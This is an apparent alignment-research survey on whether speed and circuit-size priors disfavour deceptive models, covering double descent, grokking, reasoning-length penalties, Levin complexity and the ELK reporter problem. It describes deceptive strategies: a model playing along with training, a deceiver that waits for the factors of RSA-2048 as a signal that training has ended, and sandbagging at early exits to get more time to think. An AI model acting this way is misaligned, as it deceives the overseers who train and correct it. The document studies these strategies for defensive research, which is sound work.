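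The false connections arise because three loops don't spread the information completely, and in training the network learns to reduce the resulting error by mixing in a small uniform value that links every point to every other. Each further loop increases that value's share of the output. By Yang and colleagues' formula, if the graph-dependent part of the output keeps 99% of its weight after three loops, it keeps about 75% after six, 43% after seven and 8% after eight.

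More stable looped networks can extrapolate further. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) tested looped networks on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. When trained on rollouts (series of successive updates), one variant that rescales the signal passed between layers extrapolated to a depth of 60 in every training run.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how looped networks fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The networks were trained to follow chains of up to 11 relations between invented entities. One network used the intended algorithm, keeping the current entity in a fixed place and applying the next relation to it at each loop, and it continued to do so beyond the training length. On inputs of length 30, however, only 5.5% of the measured steps were correct.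 Replacing the network's internal state with the state from the same chain cut to length 20 raised this to 83.6%. The network could still apply the next relation, but the state it applied it to had deteriorated. It also rarely recovered from an error. Without recovery, an error rate of 1% per step leaves only about 60% of chains correct after 50 steps.

Correct answers on long chains don't prove that a network runs the whole loop. In another task from the same paper, each step multiplies the current number by the next number on a list, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 50 as the divisor, a network gave correct answers beyond the training length, although Liang and colleagues could recover the early intermediate results only weakly. Those results don't always affect the answer. For example, multiplying by 10 at one step and by 5 at the next, adding 1 each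 time, always leaves 6, whatever the earlier number was. Prime divisors don't cause this loss of information, and with them both types of network studied almost always failed to generalize to longer chains.

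## What experiments on neural networks show about speed and generalization

A standard neural network does the same arithmetic on every input. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others performs a million multiplications, whether its weights encode a lookup table, a general rule or nothing useful. In a 2024 online debate about whether training is likely to produce deceptive models, a critic of Hubinger's argued that speed priors and circuit priors are therefore irrelevant to deep learning. The critic's reasoning was that training adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and runtime, so it never chooses between a fast program and a slow one. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, but the critic did not see how.

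The critic is right about runtime in such a network. A runtime penalty would add the same constant for every setting of the weights, so it could not favour any of them. Computation can still be scarce inside the network, because units that do one job are less available for another. Carlsmith could therefore argue that thinking about escape takes capacity away from the task. But this competition for units is closer to a limit on circuit size than to a penalty on time, and it is weak in a network with spare capacity.

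Other arrangements let runtime vary. Developers choose a model's size before training, and a larger model performs more operations per input. A looped transformer can apply its layers more or fewer times. Some networks have small classifiers, called early exits, attached to intermediate layers, and the network stops at the first exit that gives a confident enough answer. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass through the network for each token (a word or part of a word), so 6,000 tokens of reasoning take twenty times as many passes as 300.

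Kohli et al. and Jung et al. set the number of loops themselves, so their results show what extra runtime does, but not what a network would learn if each loop were penalized. Evidence about selection for speed comes mainly from comparing models of different sizes and from penalizing written reasoning.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises. Error falls as the model becomes flexible enough to capture the real pattern, and rises when it becomes so flexible that it also fits accidents of the training sample. In large neural networks, however, error peaks around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again as the network grows further. Researchers call this double descent.

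In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training images a wrong label. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak where training error reached roughly zero, and fell again. They found similar peaks in other types of network, including transformers trained to translate. With correct labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

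Their intuition is that at the threshold only one model effectively fits the data. In CIFAR-10, 7,500 of the 50,000 training labels were wrong, and a network with barely enough capacity has to distort everything else it has learned to reproduce them. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels while still doing well on new images. Theorists have an exact account of this for linear models and a few related ones, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), they still have no complete one for deep networks.

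In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses double descent as evidence against speed priors. Larger models take more computation, so the fastest model that fits the data is the smallest one that fits. That model is at the interpolation threshold, where generalization is worst. More data would not move it off this peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a larger training set usually lowers test error overall but also shifts the peak towards larger models, because fitting more examples takes a larger network.

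### How far the inference reaches

In the double-descent experiments, the network at the threshold is the smallest one that a particular training method can fit to the data, but a smaller circuit might also fit. Training for longer, for instance, lets a smaller network reach zero training error. For parity on 20 bits, the smallest circuit that fits 1,000 correct labels is almost certainly right on every other string too, though wrong labels would force even the smallest circuit to store exceptions. The experiments did not search for the smallest circuit, so they provide little evidence about an ideal prior on circuit size.

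The accuracy lost by choosing the smallest network that fits the training data also varies a good deal. In one experiment in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), simple networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from 10,000 examples. Accuracy on new digits was 89.7% with 6,514 parameters, 95.4% with 27,562 (the threshold for fitting the training examples), and 96.9% with about 930,000. The smallest network that fit was therefore 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the one with about 930,000 parameters. Error did not peak as these networks grew, but it did for a different type of network trained on CIFAR-10 in the same study.

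Early stopping or regularization can remove the double descent peak in test error. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 study, says the peak appears when training uses neither. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that these methods may be why double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size.

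The peak also depends on predicting with a single network. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared ordinary training with an approximate Bayesian method that adds noise to the training steps, so that the weights keep moving among settings that fit well, and then averages the predictions. The averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak. In one test the labels were drawn at random from ten classes, so the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. The loss of the averaged predictions stayed near that value, while the loss from ordinary training was about four times as high at the peak.

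Schmidhuber's speed prior also averages over programs instead of picking the fastest, so it might avoid the peak in the same way. Cheng and Spiegel did not test this, because their prior concerned the size of the weights, not the amount of computation. Hubinger's argument is still relevant to anyone who shrinks a network until it barely fits the data and then uses that one network.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that larger models past the threshold fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible. In that case the larger network is slower, because it performs more operations per input, but it has a shorter description. It also generalizes better, as one would expect from a simplicity prior.

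### Width and depth

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that double-descent experiments vary the width of a network, and that all networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. Whether this answers Hubinger depends on how speed is measured. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications, but these can be done in parallel, and the number of layers computed in sequence stays the same. The experiments are therefore evidence about total operations and circuit size, but hardly at all about sequential steps.

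Hubinger grants in his post that the argument from double descent does not seem to apply if speed is measured by depth. Studies of how performance scales with size have found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth do equally well, so networks can perform well even under a heavy penalty on depth. But he says that using depth means giving up half of the possible speed priors, because network depth corresponds to circuit depth and worst-case runtime, but not to circuit size or average runtime.

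*The Depth Delusion* (2026) claims that adding layers beyond a critical depth makes a language model worse. Its best model with about 7 billion parameters had 32 layers. A narrower one with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 nats higher, although training it took only 10% less computation. The paper also extrapolates to much larger models and suggests that Llama-3 70B, which has 80 layers, is far beyond its critical depth of about 22. This looks doubtful, since the best depths in the paper's own experiments were 24, 40 and 32 layers for models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

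Even if shallower language models do just as well on average, that is weak evidence about how they do on tasks with long chains of dependent steps, such as the permutations for which transformers needed 13 layers. Such tasks may be too rare in ordinary text to affect the average loss much. They are also the tasks where a penalty on depth would probably favour a lookup table over the intended computation.

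### Grokking and circuit efficiency

A network of fixed size can also switch from memorizing to generalizing during training. In grokking, a network first fits its training data almost perfectly but fails on new data, then succeeds on new data after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), attributed this to competition between two circuits, or mechanisms, inside the network. One memorizes the training examples and the other applies a general rule. The network learns to memorize sooner, but the general circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, therefore gradually strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorizing one.

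A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so the weights it needs grow with the training set. A general circuit already gets new examples right, so it does not have to change. This implies that the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights than the general one only when the training set is below a critical size.

To test the theory, Varma and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 113² = 12,769 possible questions. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The researchers then continued training networks that had learned to answer all the questions, but on only some of them. When that subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing, and their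 accuracy on the remaining questions fell to almost zero. The drop was sharp and came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory had predicted. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy, which is what a mixture of two evenly matched circuits, one that memorizes and one that applies the rule, would produce.

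Efficiency in this work means parameter norm, the overall size of the weights, and not runtime. The network performs the same number of operations whether it memorizes or applies the rule, and halving every weight halves the norm without changing that number. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence about speed priors. The reasoning still applies to a penalty on any quantity that grows with the number of memorized examples but stays constant for the rule. Circuit size is such a quantity, but runtime on a random-access machine is not if a memory read counts as one step.

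Researchers still disagree about whether parameter norm drives the delayed shift from memorization to generalization. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), all 14 runs with a clear delay had a lower norm when they generalized than when they memorized, and runs whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) presents evidence that the norm causally controls the length of the delay. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in networks trained without weight decay, whose norm rose throughout training.

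*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tested the effect of the norm separately from the effect of what the network learns, and found that a low norm is not necessary for generalization. The researchers gave networks an extra training objective that reflected the structure of the task, which raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. The fastest of these networks generalized 2.75 times sooner than the same network without the extra objective. When the researchers imposed the same norms on ordinary training, none of the 15 runs generalized.

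Varma and colleagues called their own explanation incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They guessed that gradient descent has some other built-in preference for general circuits. There is some evidence of a critical dataset size beyond small arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites 2024 work that found one in language models, with larger models needing more data before they generalized.

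### Length penalties on reasoning models

When a model writes out its reasoning, training can select for shorter runtime directly. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the reward also falls with every token, training favours shorter reasoning. This penalises average runtime, but it differs from a speed prior over all programs. It adjusts a model that can already reason, and it can sacrifice correct answers for speed as well as favour the faster of two equally accurate methods.

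The appendix of *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example of a bad trade. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, was trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for each token. The tests were sets of arithmetic word problems. MultiArith and SVAMP overlap with the model's earlier training data, while GSM-Hard lies outside it. The table compares the model before the penalty and after 50 training steps.

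| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41.3 | 17.7 | 97.8% | 83.9% |
| SVAMP | 40.1 | 16.6 | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 29.4 | 53.9% | 35.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 | 39.5 | 15.3% | 8.1% |

The model shortened its answers by about 60% on every test, but it lost only about 15% of its correct answers on MultiArith and SVAMP, compared with 34% on GSM8K and 47% on GSM-Hard. This still increased the reward. On GSM8K, using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245, while the lost accuracy subtracted 0.183. The result shows the effect of setting the penalty per token too high, not that every speed penalty would do similar damage.

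A uniform penalty per token also falls most heavily on hard problems. In a sample of 3,000 problems with eight attempts each, *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones, so the total penalty on a correct answer is about three times as large for hard problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives this imbalance as one reason simple length penalties often reduce accuracy.

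Easy training problems can hide the damage from a speed penalty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models on GSM8K and suggests that the problems were so simple for its 7-billion-parameter model that the model could cut its reasoning by 90% and still answer correctly. As with the colliding spheres, a speed penalty can remove work that the training data didn't require.

### Shorter reasoning without lower accuracy

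Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that poor optimization, rather than the length penalty itself, caused most of the accuracy losses in earlier work. They used the simplest length penalty, which gives no reward to any answer above a fixed length. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and tested the model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

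With the usual training method, accuracy kept falling as answers became shorter. At the start, the model got no reward on any of its 16 attempts for almost half of the problems, mostly because its answers were too long, so it learned nothing from those problems. The team normalized rewards across the whole batch of problems, allowed larger updates to improbable tokens, and discarded problems on which all attempts received the same reward. With these changes, the model regained its original accuracy while using over 70% fewer tokens. Training on a smaller dataset cut answer length by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging the resulting model with the original restored the accuracy and still used 47% fewer tokens.

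A length limit penalizes worst-case runtime, since answers below the limit are not penalized. During training, the model first shortened its answers sharply, then lengthened them again until they reached the limit. The experiment shows that a model can keep its accuracy under a much lower limit, but it doesn't show what the model would do if every token were penalized.

A penalty can also target particular steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) most heavily penalizes reasoning steps that do little to raise the model's probability of the correct answer. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, and accuracy was 5.7% higher than the base model's. Some of that gain may come from the additional reinforcement learning rather than the shorter reasoning.

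Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, controlled for this by training otherwise matched models without a penalty and with penalties of different kinds and strengths. They used three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics and programming. In most cases, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the version without a penalty did as well as or slightly better than the best penalized one.

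Nohara and colleagues also found that the most common answer among many attempts at the same problem was correct more often as reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning moved the model's answers towards the right one but also made them vary more between attempts. A moderate speed penalty can therefore improve single answers by reducing this variation, but a user who takes the most common of many answers would still do better with longer reasoning.

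A penalty on length does not always keep answers short. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), when training rewarded brevity, Qwen3-4B at first wrote shorter reasoning without losing accuracy. Later in training, its answers grew longer again, mainly because the incorrect answers got longer.

### Unfamiliar problems

Several studies trained models to solve mathematics problems briefly and then tested them on other subjects. In *ExpThink* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters used fewer tokens, and its score rose from 16.0% to 25.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and the improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning. The same model's rise from 38.8% to 44.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is more informative because both scores are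 well above chance. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 47.2% on GPQA-Diamond, the best result among the methods compared.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a similar outcome on GPQA. Its model learned to skip written reasoning on the 31.3% of questions that did not seem to need it. Answers became 51.0% shorter on average, and accuracy was the highest of the methods tested.

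Some methods penalize output length only once a model can solve a problem reliably. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) found this restriction essential for keeping performance stable. Models trained this way on mathematics also wrote less on other tasks, including tasks that used software tools. Xiaomi trained a recent large model with a related penalty, which applies only when enough attempts at a problem succeed, and states in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that the penalty improves generalization.

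These results count against the view that pressure for speed always harms generalization. But they mostly concern models that wrote more than they needed to, and questions on an unfamiliar subject do not necessarily require more computation than the training problems did. An unrolled loop may fail on problems that need more steps than any in training. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best reasoning budget on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level to 7,500 on the hardest. A model that had learned from easy problems to stop after 1,000 tokens could therefore fail on the hardest ones and still do well on short science questions.

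## Priors that charge for both length and runtime

A lookup table is fast because it stores its answers, but storing them makes it long. A prior that penalizes description length as well as runtime can therefore give the table a low probability. Whether it also gives deceptive models a low probability depends on how many bits of description length carry the same penalty as one unit of runtime.

### Levin's cost

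The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a charge that grows only with the logarithm of runtime. The cost of a program *p* that prints the output *x* is

Kt-cost(*p*, *x*) = |*p*| + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*),

where |*p*| is the program's length in bits and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the runtime adds one bit. The formula reflects how long it takes to find the program by brute force. There are 2^|*p*| strings of |*p*| bits, so running each of them for *t* steps takes 2^|*p*| × *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is Levin's cost.

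Suppose a rule is 200 bits long and takes 10,000 steps to run, while a table of 1,000 training examples is 21,000 bits long and takes 32 steps. Levin's cost is much lower for the rule. A linear penalty, which adds a fixed number of bits for every step, can favour either one, depending on that number.

| Charge | Cost of the rule | Cost of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's cost | 213 | 21,005 |
| Length plus 1 bit per step | 10,200 | 21,032 |
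| Length plus 3 bits per step | 30,200 | 21,096 |

The table takes 9,968 fewer steps than the rule but needs 20,800 more bits, so the prior favors the table once the penalty per step exceeds about 2.1 bits. That threshold rises with the amount of data. With a hundred times as many examples, the table needs 2,100,000 bits, and if a lookup still takes 32 steps, the prior favors the rule until the penalty reaches about 211 bits per step.

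Which program a linear charge favours also depends on how long the run is. In the example of spheres in a box, a fixed list of neighbours takes 120,000 bits and saves 600 operations per time step compared with a list that the program keeps rebuilding. At one bit per operation, the linear charge favours the fixed list on any run of more than 200 time steps. Levin's cost never favours it, because the rebuilt list takes 1.1 times as many operations however long the run is, and that factor adds only 0.14 bits.

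### Two speed priors built on it

Schmidhuber defined his speed prior through a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, every program of at most *i* bits gets 2^(*i* − |*p*|) steps. A three-bit program that needs four steps first finishes in phase 5, because 2^(5 − 3) = 4. In general, a program first finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its Levin cost. The prior weight of a string *x* is

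S_Fast(*x*) = Σᵢ 2^(−*i*) × Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where the inner sum covers the programs that print *x* in phase *i*. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this equals the sum of 2^(−2|*p*|) / *t*(*p*, *x*) over all programs that print *x*. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also gets less weight within each phase.

Their own variant uses Levin's cost directly:

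S_Kt(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|) / *t*(*p*, *x*).

Under S_Kt, adding one bit to a program's length lowers its weight as much as doubling its runtime does, while under S_Fast it lowers the weight as much as quadrupling the runtime. Under both priors, the strings that no program can print within *t* steps have a total weight of at most about 1/*t*.

Under both priors, the fastest programs eventually dominate the prediction as the sequence gets longer, but the sequence may have to be extremely long. Suppose one program needs *n*² steps to print *n* bits, and another needs only *n* steps but is 100 bits longer. Under S_Kt, the faster program has more weight only once *n* exceeds 2^100, so the shorter program has more weight on any sequence that anyone could observe.

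The definitions assume a machine that reads its program from a tape, so a 21,000-bit table takes at least 21,000 steps and is slower than the 10,000-step rule. The table takes 32 steps only if it is already in random-access memory.

### What the 2016 paper proves

Filan and colleagues consider a predictor that sees a sequence one bit at a time and uses S_Kt to guess the next bit. If some program prints the sequence, the number of errors the predictor makes on the first *n* bits is at most 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) times that program's Levin cost for those bits. For example, if the program is 200 bits long and needs *n*² steps to print *n* bits, the predictor makes at most 304 errors in the first thousand bits and at most 332 in the first million. If a program prints the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of *n*, the number of errors grows no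 faster than log *n*.

Some errors are unavoidable on random sequences, so the paper compares the S_Kt predictor with one that knows the true probabilities. If a polynomial-time program can compute these probabilities to within a constant factor, the S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds the informed predictor's expected loss *L* by at most 2*D* + 2√(*LD*), where *D* grows as log *n*. The extra loss per bit therefore shrinks towards zero.

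Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, has the same logarithmic limit on non-random sequences, but nobody has proved a useful limit for random ones. Because S_Fast counts length twice, the proof only shows that its weight for a string is at least roughly the square of the true probability. For *n* fair coin flips, the resulting limit on the extra loss grows in proportion to *n*, so it rules nothing out. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast actually does perform worse on random sequences.

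Neither prior is practical to compute. With the best methods in the paper, approximating the prior to any fixed relative accuracy takes exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. No polynomial-time program can do it for either. If one could approximate S_Kt, another could use it to print, at every position, whichever bit is less likely under S_Kt. S_Kt would then mispredict every bit, but it should make only logarithmically many errors on a sequence that takes polynomial time to print. On sequences that are easy to compute, approximating S_Fast takes polynomial time and approximating S_Kt takes exponential time. A polynomial bound can still include an enormous constant. FAST needs about 2^223 steps to reach phase 214, in which the 200-bit rule first finishes.

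These theorems limit how many errors the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. A program that predicts perfectly for a million bits and then deliberately gets one important bit wrong would barely affect the count.

### The price of ten extra steps

In Carlsmith's example, a deceptive model uses ten of its 10,000 steps to decide to play along with training. Suppose these ten steps are added to the 10,000-step rule, and that having a simpler goal makes the deceptive version's description 10 bits shorter. Under Levin's cost, the extra steps add 0.0014 bits, so the deceptive version's total is still almost 10 bits lower. Its total would be higher only if the extra reasoning multiplied the runtime by more than 2^10 = 1,024.

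A linear penalty between 1 and 2.1 bits per step favours the honest version, and a higher one favours the lookup table. If the simpler goal saves 30 bits, the penalty must exceed 3 bits per step for the honest version to beat the program with that goal. No linear penalty then selects the honest version, because the lookup table beats both programs at that rate. With a hundred times as much data, any penalty between 3 and 211 bits per step selects the honest version.

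Because Levin complexity counts only the logarithm of runtime, it avoids favoring lookup tables, but it also barely penalizes the extra computation that deceptive reasoning takes. A linear runtime penalty can discourage both lookup tables and deception, but only if the training set is large enough and someone knows roughly how much description length deception would save.

### Three kinds of planner

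*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post that grew out of conversations with Hubinger, argues that a well-chosen mixed prior would disfavour deception. The post compares three programs. Each contains a search for good actions, a goal for rating them, and the knowledge that it is in training and that there is a world outside.

The honest program stores a description of what training rewards and pursues that. The simple deceiver stores only the simplest possible goal, which has nothing to do with the task. On every input, it must work out that it should play along with training and what training rewards. The fast deceiver skips this reasoning by storing both goals and a test for whether training has ended. It could check whether its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. The developers cannot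 fake this signal during training because they don't know the factors.

| Program | Stores, besides the shared search and knowledge | Computes, besides the shared work on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | What training rewards | Nothing |
| Simple deceiver | The simplest goal and a link between training and the outside world | Its strategy and what training rewards |
| Fast deceiver | What training rewards, the simplest goal and the test | The test |

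The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so it loses at every exchange rate. The simple deceiver is slower too, but it may be shorter, so here the rate matters. Suppose the honest program uses 1,000 extra bits to store what training rewards, and the deceiver needs 50,000 steps to work it out. With a linear charge, the honest program wins if a step costs more than 0.02 bits. (The inequality printed in the post for this comparison runs the wrong way, though the surrounding text has it right.)

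Levin's measure gives the opposite result. If the honest program takes a million steps in all, the deceiver takes 1,050,000. The extra steps add 0.07 bits, and the deceiver wins by almost 1,000. The post applies the exchange rate to each part of a program separately and adds up the results, with a footnote that this is probably not exact. For a logarithmic penalty it is badly wrong, because an extra step adds less to the penalty as the program gets slower.

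The post's intuition is that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller total penalty than rederiving it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. The post cites chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics can match an exponential increase in computing power. This example shows how much time stored knowledge can save, but not how many bits the knowledge takes up, so it does not establish the time saved per bit. The post also considers whether searches nested inside searches could keep reducing the penalty for rederivation, but doubts it, partly because nothing of the kind seems to occur in nature.

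Even if the argument succeeds, the "honest" program may still pursue a stand-in for the intended goal. The argument also covers only deception that the prior favours, so it doesn't address the possibility that a model might acquire a bad goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and protect that goal later.

### Objections to the comparison

Hubinger's objection about memory applies here too. The post concedes that a speed prior may have no effect on a model that can carry notes from one training episode to the next. If the simple deceiver spends 50,000 steps once and uses the conclusion in a million later episodes, that averages 0.05 steps per episode, and notes kept outside the weights add nothing to its description length. The post therefore recommends building models without such memory. One commenter suggested measuring thinking time per chess move or per predicted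 word instead of per episode. This would let a speed prior apply within a single long episode, but averaging over many moves would still spread out the steps used for a deduction made once.

Another commenter objected to the shared search routine. All three programs in the post call the same routine and give it a goal to pursue, but nobody knows how to train a network in which goals and planning are separate. The post's author replied that the argument doesn't need a clean separation, and that a goal made up of many heuristics built into the search would take up even more space. This is partly convincing, because a deceiver that needs a second set of heuristics for a goal it never pursues in training would lose much of its advantage in length. But the comparison works by cancelling what the three programs have in common. If the honest program and the deceivers plan in different ways, there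 may be little to cancel, and the differences in their planning could outweigh the terms in the table.

A third objection is that a capable model has to work out what people want from it anyway, so most of the deceiver's extra reasoning would be part of the task and the speed gap would be small. The author answered that an honest model could also rely on working out what people want. A customer-service chatbot whose goal is to do whatever people seem to want sees that they want politeness and is polite. A chatbot that wants to make paperclips has to conclude that it should please its overseers for now before it can take the same step. The commenter eventually agreed that the deceiver is either slower or more complex, but neither of them could say by how much.

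Hubinger's objection centers on that uncertainty. Many arguments for speed priors, including some of his own, have the form "there exists a speed prior such that", which is of little use without a way to find that prior. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests measuring how long current models take to rederive a given fact, but reports no such measurement.

### The translator and the imitator

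Hubinger developed his doubts about mixed priors while working on a different problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and includes a predictor of what the security cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer.

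At least two reporters would do well in training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and uses it to answer. A human imitator works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief replaces the camera's view with a picture of the diamond, only the translator gives the right answer.

A penalty on computation might favour the translator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator only has to look it up, whereas the imitator has to run a model of human reasoning to answer a single question. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size. As the predictor's model grows, finding the right part of it takes a longer description and eventually more time, so for a large enough predictor the imitator is both shorter and faster.

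The Alignment Research Center hoped that the imitator would never finish its work. Perfect inference about the world is intractable, so an imitator could always improve by doing more inference, while the translator can use the predictor's inference without repeating it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers this more hopeful than its earlier proposals, but only if two conditions hold. The training questions must be hard enough for the extra inference to matter, and translation must save more time relative to its length than any other change to the imitator would. Hard questions don't help if both reporters fail on them, as they would if the answer depended on breaking a strong code.

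In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger replies that the speed penalty cannot do this alone, since a strong enough one selects a table. The prior therefore also needs a substantial length penalty, which brings back the original problem, because the translator may be much longer than the imitator. Suppose the imitator has a million bits and takes 100,000 steps, while the translator has ten million bits and takes 1,000 steps. The prior favors the translator if the penalty per step is more than about 91 bits. If a larger predictor raises the translator's length to 100 million bits, the penalty must exceed 1,000 bits per step. Once the translator is longer than a table of all the training answers, no penalty per step selects it, because the table is both shorter and faster. Under Levin's cost, the translator's speed makes up for less than seven bits of extra length in either case.

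Hubinger says he found many terms that help the translator more than the imitator when added to a simplicity prior, but none that works without one. He objects that a mixed prior gives no guarantee in the worst case, where the translator can be arbitrarily complex. This objection does not show that the translator would lose in a typical case. But no weighting of length against runtime can help if the imitator is both simpler and faster. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers such a case, and adds that a scrambled version of the imitator would also be simpler and faster than the translator. Training tasks meant to expose imitation would not reveal this scrambled version.

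A more refined penalty also counts the predictor's computation that the reporter relies on. This favors the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has determined what happens to the diamond, over the imitator, which needs the finished video. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a counterexample in which a thief tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can determine whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either is determined finishes before the translator and says that the diamond is safe, so the penalty favors that reporter instead.

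The same source suggests comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalizing inconsistencies. An imitator would then have to keep its answers consistent across situations it hasn't seen, which might take more computation than answering truthfully. The Alignment Research Center suspects a fast way to cheat still exists, but considers its own argument for this far from conclusive.

### Circuit size has no dial

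Circuit size already penalizes length, so we don't have to choose how to weigh length against runtime. Hubinger considers this the best answer to the problem of not knowing the right balance. Circuit size still fixes a balance between the two. Because a circuit needs separate gates for every pass of a loop, its size penalizes repeated computation much as a linear runtime penalty does.

Circuit size therefore penalizes deceptive reasoning far more than Levin's cost does. If the simple deceiver goes through the same 50,000 steps on every input, its circuit needs thousands of gates to compute a result that a smaller circuit could store directly, as in Christiano's argument about hard-coding the answer "yes".

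In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger saw no clear reason why this particular balance should select honest models or direct translators, but no strong reason why it shouldn't. He had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models, but by 2024 he no longer did. Finding any prior that reasonably excludes deceptive alignment seemed out of reach to him, and he expected more from experiments. His 2019 argument that minimal circuits can themselves contain a search gives one reason for doubt, whatever the balance between length and runtime.

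### Raising the budget slowly

Limiting computation avoids having to choose how heavily to penalize it. Colognese describes an idealized procedure, called computational annealing, that starts with a low limit on average computation over the training tasks and searches only among programs within it. The limit rises slowly until some program performs well. If the search is thorough, that program is close to the fastest one that can do the task, and a program that uses part of its computation for scheming should appear only later. To save time, developers can raise the limit quickly at first, lower it until no good program remains, and then raise it again more slowly.

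*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes a similar method for networks that can make several passes before acting. Training starts with a few passes per action and adds more until performance is good enough. Developers have a reason to do this anyway, because using fewer passes per episode allows more training episodes with the same compute. With a total of a million passes, they can train for 250,000 episodes at four passes each, but only 200,000 at five.

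At each budget, ordinary training would favour the simplest program that fits within it. The honest program should succeed first, because the simple deceiver has to do everything the honest program does and more. But the budget rises in jumps. If one pass provides 1,000 steps, an honest program that needs 3,200 steps and a deceiver that needs 3,210 both become possible at four passes. Training would then favour the simpler of the two, which may be the deceiver. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* makes this criticism in general terms, and adds that the method probably needs too much computation to be competitive and that "good enough" performance has no sharp boundary. Early exits allow the budget to rise in smaller increments, but Colognese warns that an already deceptive model could deliberately do badly at them to get more time to think.

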